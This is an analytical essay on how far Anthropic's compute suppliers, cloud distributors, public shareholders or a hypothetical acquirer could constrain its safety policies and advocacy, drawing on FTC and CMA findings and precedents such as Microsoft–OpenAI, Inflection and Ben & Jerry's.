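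Anthropic could replace the missing capacity on the short-term market. It told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" but didn't say by how much, so the table uses a 50% premium. If Anthropic couldn't replace the capacity, it would have to cut back and lose sales. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, which gives a rough idea of how much it would lose.

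| | A third of Google's capacity is late | All of Google's capacity is late |
|---|---|---|
| Compute missing for one quarter | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Extra cost of replacing it | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue lost without a replacement, if research and customer service shrink equally | $1.7 billion | $5.2 billion |

The smaller delay would hurt Anthropic but wouldn't endanger it. An extra $0.5 billion is close to the company's entire third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, but it is tiny compared with the money from the listing. Anthropic could also protect its customers by taking chips away from research, though this would delay its next model and might leave its safety researchers with fewer chips. Losing all of Google's capacity for a quarter would be far worse, especially if other suppliers had nothing to spare.

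Google would lose money too. Anthropic pays only as capacity arrives, so Google would have to wait for its $1 billion. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $200 billion at the closing price on November 20, so a 1% fall in the shares would cost it about $2 billion on paper. Amazon has similar reasons to want Anthropic to do well. Rijo notes that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. But Google's interests are mixed, because it also sells Gemini, which might win some of the customers that Claude lost.

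Google could also disguise a deliberate delay as an ordinary one, since data centers often open late. Anthropic warned investors that some suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." Anthropic might suspect a punishment but be unable to prove it. It could leave the contract only if the delay amounted to a serious breach that Google failed to fix.

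SpaceXAI could do more damage without breaking its contract. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. SpaceXAI can give 90 days' notice to end either agreement for any reason, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this expensive capacity first once cheaper capacity arrives. But about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or could end early, and nearly all of that spending comes after September 2027. If SpaceXAI gave notice in January, Anthropic would lose capacity before most replacements were ready.

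Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, would have to give up a great deal of income to cut off Anthropic's supply of chips. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic. For now the two companies need each other. Anthropic would be most at risk of losing the chips if SpaceXAI found another buyer or wanted them for its own models.

Anthropic therefore has only limited resource independence. It could probably lose Microsoft and still compete. It might survive losing Google or Amazon if it had a year to adapt, but it would probably fall behind if it lost either on short notice. Buying from several suppliers has still helped, because no single supplier can shut Anthropic down, and each one knows that a rival would take the business.

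### Selling through the clouds

Anthropic's partners also control much of its access to customers. Nearly half of its sales come through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, and it pays each provider a fee on what it sells there. A partner could apply pressure by asking for a higher fee, promoting its own model or stopping its sales staff from recommending Claude. Anthropic signs its own contracts with these customers, so it knows who they are and could try to move them elsewhere. Many customers would hesitate to move because they already keep their data with their cloud provider.

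Some distribution terms could directly affect a safety decision. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes at least one deal in which the lab, which the FTC did not identify, could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a term could prevent a lab from first offering a risky model to a few customers whom its own staff could monitor.

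### What the FTC saw and what it could publish

The FTC learned about these terms by sending legally binding orders for private documents to the five companies in its study. It asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and their practical effects on product releases, oversight rights and the subjects of regular meetings. The companies sent material until September 2024. FTC staff combined it with public information and published their findings in January 2025, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

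At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the partner advance notice of important decisions. A partner with these rights could object to a safety policy or a public campaign before it became public. The staff wrote that partners had used such rights to varying degrees, but passages that might show how are blacked out.

Two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so anything the staff found in "multiple" partnerships must apply to at least one of Anthropic's. These findings include a partner's access to some of a lab's core technology and restrictions on sharing certain benefits with other clouds. Findings about "at least one" partnership could all be about OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

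Partners could also learn a lot about the labs. One received weekly revenue figures, and at least one partnership let employees of each company work inside the other. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A partner with this information would know when a lab was short of cash or chips, and therefore when the lab would find it hardest to refuse a request. It would also have a head start in building a replacement.

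The companies' financial filings are incomplete in a different way. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not name Akamai.

### Britain's three decisions

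Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether any of the partnerships counted as a merger it could investigate, a narrower question than the FTC's. A partnership can count as one without a majority stake if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small to meet the legal tests for a merger review. The decision is therefore little evidence of how much influence Amazon has. In November 2024, the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since taken control.

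The CMA's Google decision is the best official evidence that a partner doesn't control Anthropic's policy, but it is out of date. At the time, Anthropic's publicly reported spending commitment to Google was at least $3 billion, and the minimum is now about forty times as large. Google's shares still carry no vote, but Anthropic would now suffer more if the relationship went wrong.

### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

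OpenAI's history with Microsoft shows how much power a partner can have without a vote. The table compares Microsoft's position before and after OpenAI's restructuring. Most of the earlier terms come from the FTC's study, and the later ones come from the two companies' October 2025 announcement.

| | Before the restructuring | Terms announced in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board | An observer without a vote, until July 2024 | No right to appoint directors |
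| Financial interest | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion | A stake of roughly 27% |
| Cloud | OpenAI's exclusive provider; from January 2025, first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| Technology | Broad rights to use OpenAI's models and research | Rights to models and products until 2032, with shorter rights to research |

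The earlier terms mattered in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft couldn't overrule the decision, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board took Altman back within days.

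Microsoft was only one of several reasons Altman returned to OpenAI. The staff were furious, other investors wanted him back, and the directors had explained their decision to fire him badly. But the staff's threat to leave was credible largely because Microsoft could hire them all. A body like Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if it tried to replace the chief executive for safety reasons and a partner with spare chips offered to hire the staff.

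The restructuring gave OpenAI more freedom to choose its suppliers and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could bargain for that freedom because other companies wanted its business and investors valued it highly. Anthropic has avoided an exclusive cloud provider since its first large deals, so it has never needed to make concessions to get out of an exclusive deal.

### Has Anthropic gone quiet?

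Anthropic has taken public positions on some subjects where its partners disagree with it, which we would not expect if dependence had silenced it. Amazon and Google were lobbying for a ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic also signed a White House accord that neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed. It has supported limits on Nvidia's chip exports since before Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it, and Amodei repeated that support in September 2026.

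Anthropic's public positions also became bolder after its largest deals. Google's agreement came in March 2026 and Amazon's in April. Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models in June and called for a slowdown in September. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. All three moves could have reduced the income of companies that rent chips to Anthropic or resell Claude.

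Anthropic has twice loosened its safety commitments shortly before a deal with a partner, which could suggest that the partners influenced it. It dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, a few weeks before the Google agreement, and widened the exceptions in its safety framework in October 2024, a month before Amazon invested another $4 billion. But Anthropic has raised money so often that almost any change in policy falls within a few months of a deal. Its stated reasons for the February change, that rivals were not showing the same restraint and that governments had failed to act, also explain it without any influence from Google.

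This kind of evidence shows only positions that Anthropic held in public and then dropped, so it misses self-censorship, which leaves no statement to compare. A policy researcher who expects Amazon to be angry might never propose a campaign, or a manager might soften a sentence in a draft because a contract is up for renewal. Both could do this without hearing from a partner, and they might not even admit the reason to themselves. Anthropic could also have other sensible reasons to stay quiet, since it can't fight over every issue.

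A better test would be to list the issues on which Anthropic's stated principles imply a clear view, and sort them by how much that view would cost its partners. If Anthropic spoke out less on the costly issues, and more on them after it found another supplier, dependence would be a likely explanation. One such issue is whether regulators should limit cloud companies' investments in AI labs. Former employees, court cases and official demands for documents could provide more evidence. The FTC asked the right questions in 2024, but the companies' answers covered a period when the contracts were much smaller, and most of the details are still secret.

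Judging by the public record, Anthropic's partners haven't stopped it from contradicting them on some subjects that matter a great deal to them. They might still have kept it quiet on subjects that no outsider has thought to check.

### The new shareholders

Public investors have little formal power. According to the prospectus, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, described the founders' LLC as a way to insulate Anthropic's leaders from market forces.

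The share price can still put pressure on those leaders. Anthropic may want to sell more stock to pay for compute, and a low price would make that more expensive. Many employees own stock, and they can now see every day what a decision has cost them. Some of DeepMind's researchers left partly because they hoped to get rich when a rival went public, and Anthropic could lose people if its shares fell. In October, Kahn expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026).

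Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives it some protection, because its directors can defend a costly pause more easily than directors of an ordinary company could. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Anthropic also warned buyers in its prospectus that it might delay or restrict a model.

A listed company also has to be more careful about what it says. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so lawyers have a reason to check every warning about the technology and every promise about safety. This can make the company more honest, since it can't tell investors one thing and the public another. It can also make the company's statements blander, and Mowshowitz thought the prospectus was written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

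The November pause is an early sign that the new shareholders haven't taken over Anthropic's decisions. The company announced it less than two weeks after the listing, when it had plenty of cash and a founders' share that no outside investor could outvote. A harder test would be a pause that lasted several quarters, with revenue no longer growing and the minimum payments to Google and Amazon still coming due.

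## What would a takeover of Anthropic change?

No company is known to be bidding for Anthropic, so a takeover is hypothetical. It would end Anthropic's independent ownership but leave its models, research and most of its staff in place at first. Considering what a new owner could change therefore helps show which parts of Anthropic's influence depend on who owns it.

### Who would have to agree

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so a merger would normally need approval from the board and then from a majority of the shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the founders' single share carries more votes than all the public shares combined, so a buyer would normally have to persuade both the Trust and the founders. A hostile bidder couldn't get around them by buying stock. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, only about 6% of the company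 (Anthropic, 2026), and a bidder that bought every voting share on the market would still have only 49.9% of the general vote.

The trust may be the weaker obstacle. A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it, according to a paper on corporate missions that Fortune (2026) described in June, before the listing. The forum writer loops found no such power in the charter at the time and guessed that it was in the trust's agreement, which was secret. If the power survived the listing, a buyer with the founders and the largest investors on its side might not need the trustees. The pre-listing charter would at least have given the trustees some warning, because it required Anthropic to notify them before most of its shares changed hands.

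Anthropic's founders hold the strongest veto over a sale. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, as Lichtenberg notes, so a high price should tempt them less than it would most sellers. It could still tempt them somewhat, because it would mean more money for the causes they support. Anthropic's directors would also have more freedom than most to refuse a bid. When an ordinary Delaware company sells itself for cash, its board must generally seek the best price, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board can weigh the bid against the company's purpose. Courts have rarely tested how far that freedom goes.

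Anthropic has also planned for when the founders are gone. Once their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* A bidder that could win only one group's seats each year would need at least two years to replace most directors. If the trust's share passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But those rules require them to balance that purpose against other interests, which leaves a new owner plenty of discretion.

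### The price, and when it might fall

*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its offer price. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February valued xAI at about $250 billion, a sixth as much. Google already owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would have to buy the remaining shares, worth about $1.3 trillion. At 30% above the market price, a fairly ordinary premium, it would pay about $1.7 trillion. No company has that much cash, so Google would have to pay mostly in its own stock, and its shareholders would have to accept owning a much smaller part of Google.

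A takeover is most likely after something has gone badly wrong. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing while its roughly $900 billion of commitments came due, its shares could fall far enough for a large supplier to afford it. The supplier would take on those commitments, but it would owe some of the money to itself. Anthropic would be in a poor position to demand promises about safety, much as DeepMind was when it asked Google for more independence in 2021.

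### How a competition authority might see it

US law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Each likely buyer would raise a different antitrust concern, and each would have a reason to dislike at least one of Anthropic's positions.

| Buyer | Likely competition concern | A position that could cost the buyer money |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Already owns a frontier lab | Opposing a ban on state AI laws |
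| Amazon | Could favor Claude on its cloud or withhold it from other clouds | Holding back new models that Amazon would sell |
| Microsoft | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | Letting the government block releases, including OpenAI's |
| Nvidia | Could give other labs fewer chips or worse terms | Supporting limits on chip exports |
| SpaceX | Already owns a frontier lab and rents computing power to Anthropic | Refusing some military uses |

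Google would probably face the most resistance if it tried to buy Anthropic. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of the search monopoly case, but it dropped the request the following March. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, wrote that month that the agency must keep the technology giants from controlling AI innovators "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats" (Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He also warned against rushing to regulate AI and objected when the FTC's staff speculated about possible harm from the labs' existing partnerships. His position suggests that the FTC would look closely at a purchase of Anthropic but would want firm evidence before trying to stop it.

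A crisis could weaken this obstacle too. Merger law sometimes allows a company to buy a failing rival that would otherwise close, if no other available buyer would harm competition less.

### Could Anthropic be a "maverick" on safety?

In merger law, a maverick is a company that competes more aggressively than its rivals, for example by cutting prices that they would prefer to keep high. Removing it can do more harm than its market share would suggest, because its rivals can then compete less hard. Under the American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a buyer can do the same harm by changing the maverick's incentives, even if it keeps the company open.

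In 2011, for example, a federal judge stopped H&R Block from buying TaxACT, a smaller tax software competitor that had offered free federal filing to everyone and pushed larger companies to respond. The judge focused on TaxACT's special role in holding down prices and thought it mattered little whether the company deserved the label of maverick.

TaxACT pushed its rivals to lower prices, roughly as Anthropic says it pushes its rivals to improve safety. Merger reviews have sometimes looked beyond price. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission treated privacy as something professional social networks compete on. An authority could likewise treat safeguards as part of an AI model's quality and ask whether rivals would weaken theirs if Google owned Anthropic.

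A competition authority would have trouble proving that a takeover of Anthropic would reduce competition on safety. It would need evidence that customers choose models partly for their safety, but customers can rarely judge how safe a model is. Merger law also mostly protects customers and suppliers, not outsiders such as the potential victims of a biological weapon made with a model's help.

Anthropic's call to slow down fits the doctrine especially badly. Competition authorities value a maverick because it stops rivals from coordinating, but Amodei wants rivals to coordinate to limit their progress. An official could reasonably decide that Anthropic acted as a maverick when it adopted a costly safeguard alone, and as the opposite when it asked everyone to slow down. The doctrine might therefore protect the competitive part of the race to the top, but probably not the campaign for a slowdown.

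A merger review could produce evidence of Anthropic's influence even if it didn't block the sale. Investigators can demand internal documents from the companies involved and from their competitors. Emails in which OpenAI or Google staff gave Anthropic's example as the reason for a safeguard would be much better evidence than the timing of announcements.

### The safeguards a new owner would inherit

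A parent company could make Anthropic release a model it wanted to hold back, which would stop it from setting an example. The parent could also end the November pause on new advanced models or weaken Anthropic's safety framework. In a letter to investors, which Vonk describes, the founders promise to keep Claude free of advertising and to keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The letter would not bind a new owner. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so it would have an obvious reason to reconsider keeping ads out of Claude, and any buyer that had paid more than $1 trillion would have a reason to reconsider keeping the option to slow down.

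The same parent could spread a safeguard much further than Anthropic can. If Google liked the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for help with biological weapons, it could add them to Gemini and every product that uses it. Customers and regulators might then expect similar protection from other AI companies. A parent is most likely to do this with a safeguard that is inexpensive to run or protects it from embarrassment. It would probably be more reluctant to adopt one that delays launches, because that would hold up many products at once.

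Some of Anthropic's influence would survive any sale, because its competitors have already read its interpretability research and its first safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own frameworks. A takeover would mainly affect Anthropic's influence on burdensome practices that no lab has tried yet.

### Customers who could no longer leave for Claude

A sale to Google would weaken competition for customers, just as it would weaken competition for researchers, because Google would no longer lose business when a customer switched from Gemini to Claude. But OpenAI and Meta might face more pressure if Google's sales force promoted Claude as the safer choice.

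If Google bought Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft might be slower to promote Claude to their own cloud customers, since the money would go to Google. Google might also prefer to keep Claude for itself. Claude could then lose customers who had chosen it partly because it was available on all three clouds. A takeover by Amazon or Microsoft would create the same problem with the other two. Nvidia sells no cloud service on that scale, so it might keep Claude more widely available, but it would be competing with the labs that buy its chips.

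### What regulators could still learn

Ownership would matter less to Anthropic's role in testing future rules. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to large developers whoever owns them. A new owner could weaken Anthropic's safety framework if it explained the change publicly, but it couldn't legally drop the framework or hide a critical safety incident.

A new owner could stop the work Anthropic does voluntarily before a law requires it. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which is more than any state law requires. A parent company might worry that evaluators would see secrets from its other businesses and restrict them to a few models. Regulators would then lose a working example of the access that Amodei wants Congress to require.

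A willing parent company could make the trial more informative. Google could have evaluators track how a safeguard performs on a phone, in a search engine and in an office program, which fail in different ways. Officials would learn more from the results about what a rule would cost a large company, although a start-up could still say it couldn't afford to do the same.

### Ben & Jerry's and the right to speak

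A takeover would most threaten Anthropic's public advocacy. Amazon and Google both wanted a ban on state AI laws, and as a division head at either company, Amodei would have needed permission to oppose it. A contract could try to protect his right to speak, an approach Ben & Jerry's has tested for more than 25 years.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made political campaigns part of the brand. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and gave Unilever control of the company's finances and operations. Unilever could not appoint or dismiss the independent directors at will, and they could sue if it broke the agreement.

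For a long time the arrangement between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever worked fairly well. Ben & Jerry's campaigned for same-sex marriage, and after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 it called on Americans to dismantle white supremacy. Unilever tolerated this, and the politics may even have helped sales.

The arrangement broke down over statements that hurt the parent. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. After a backlash from investors and American states, Unilever sold the Israeli business in 2022 to a local company that kept selling in the territory. The independent board sued, and the two sides settled. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements in support of Palestinian refugees. It later also accused Unilever of trying to stop criticism of Trump.

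Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute. Magnum adopted new rules for the independent board, including a term limit, that forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors. In June, Cohen complained that Magnum was "destroying" the brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum called the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026)). In July, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, said its owner had cut its funding and put its operations at risk. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026)).

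The courts have given the former directors little help so far. On August 21 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ten days later, Mirza's *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (2026) reported that the company had three new independent directors, with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and free speech. The new directors may be stubborn. Magnum blames the old board for the conflict, and in September it accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behavior (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

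Anthropic could ask for a similar board, perhaps by keeping its trust in some form. It could also get specific rights in writing, such as the right to publish safety research or testify to Congress without the owner's approval. Ben & Jerry's experience suggests these rights could last for many years. But they would be weakest when Anthropic wanted to say something that would cost its owner money, and the owner would still control the budget and could afford a long lawsuit. An ice cream brand's politics also rarely threaten the rest of its owner's business, whereas a campaign by Anthropic for limits on chip exports would threaten Nvidia's main product if Nvidia were the owner.

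A parent company could amplify Anthropic's arguments when it agreed with them. People were receptive to Hassabis's plan for a standards body partly because he was a respected Google executive. Former Anthropic employees could also keep criticizing the industry, whatever the company's new owner thought.

### Absorbing a lab without buying it

A large company might not need to buy Anthropic to take over much of its work. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of the lab Inflection AI, including Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had started it. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to use its models. Inflection remained a separate company under new management and shifted its focus to business customers.

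Although Inflection's shareholders did not have to sell their shares, Britain's CMA decided that the hiring and the license together amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The remaining company signed the Seoul safety commitments two months after the staff moved, but METR still lists it among the companies that haven't published a safety framework. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, where his views on safety could affect many more people.

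Anthropic's trust and founders' share would offer little protection against a deal like this, because employees can resign without a vote. The license might alert the trustees. According to loops, the charter before the listing required Anthropic to tell them before it transferred a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic is also many times larger than Inflection was, and most of its founders would probably have to want the move. A partner could more plausibly hire one important team, such as the people who build Anthropic's safeguards, than the whole company.

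### Would the staff walk out?

Employees' freedom to leave also limits what a new owner can do. For example, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Dario Amodei has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that people with their own vision should go and try it.

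Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and created a competitor that later pushed it towards safety frameworks and outside evaluators, though their departure did not stop OpenAI from building ChatGPT. If a new owner made Anthropic abandon its safety commitments, some of its staff could likewise leave and start a competitor. The owner would then lose people on whom much of the company's value depended.

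People who left Anthropic after a takeover would find it much harder to start a new lab now. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, which is about 0.01% of its current spending commitments. More recent founders have raised billions, but they usually need a technology giant's chips, as Jeff Dean needs Google's. Those who left could still do important research or advise governments, but they might need years to catch up enough for a rival to worry about losing customers to them.

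Staff also have the most power before the sale, when a threat to leave could lower the price or persuade the founders to refuse. Afterwards, the owner can offer large bonuses to those who stay, and people who object tend to leave one at a time. Alex Turner's resignation from DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement did not change the agreement. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave together for Microsoft, but they were not trying to enforce a safety policy.

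### The case for selling

A defender of a takeover could argue that Anthropic needs influence over rivals only because it has so little power over them. Suppose Google bought the company and put Amodei's team in charge of both Claude and Gemini. The team could then apply a safeguard to two of the five main labs' models, instead of hoping that Google would copy it. Profits from Google's other businesses could pay for a long delay that Anthropic might not be able to afford. The takeover would also leave one fewer company in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with capability and enmity both set at 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 75%.

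The point about money is the hardest to answer, because independence may force Anthropic to hurry when a richer owner would let it wait. But a richer owner might instead spend its money on catching up with competitors. Google has had large profits throughout its ownership of DeepMind, and it still pressed the lab to move faster when ChatGPT threatened its search business.

Anthropic's safeguards could also reach Google without a sale. Google can copy the published ones today or pay to use the unpublished ones, and Anthropic would keep the right to criticize Google. A sale would add something only if it let Amodei overrule Google's other executives. Because a subsidiary can't overrule its parent, he would have that power only for as long as Google's chief executive wanted him to have it. Hassabis, for example, ran Google's combined AI unit for three years before Google gave the unit's daily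 operations to someone else.

The case for a takeover is much stronger if the alternative is failure. A lab that can't pay for its chips will soon stop producing competitive models, and its example will have little influence. If Anthropic reached that point, joining a large company under a contract that protected its right to publish and to keep outside evaluators could preserve more of its influence than staying independent. Its founders would do better to negotiate those terms while they could still turn the buyer down.
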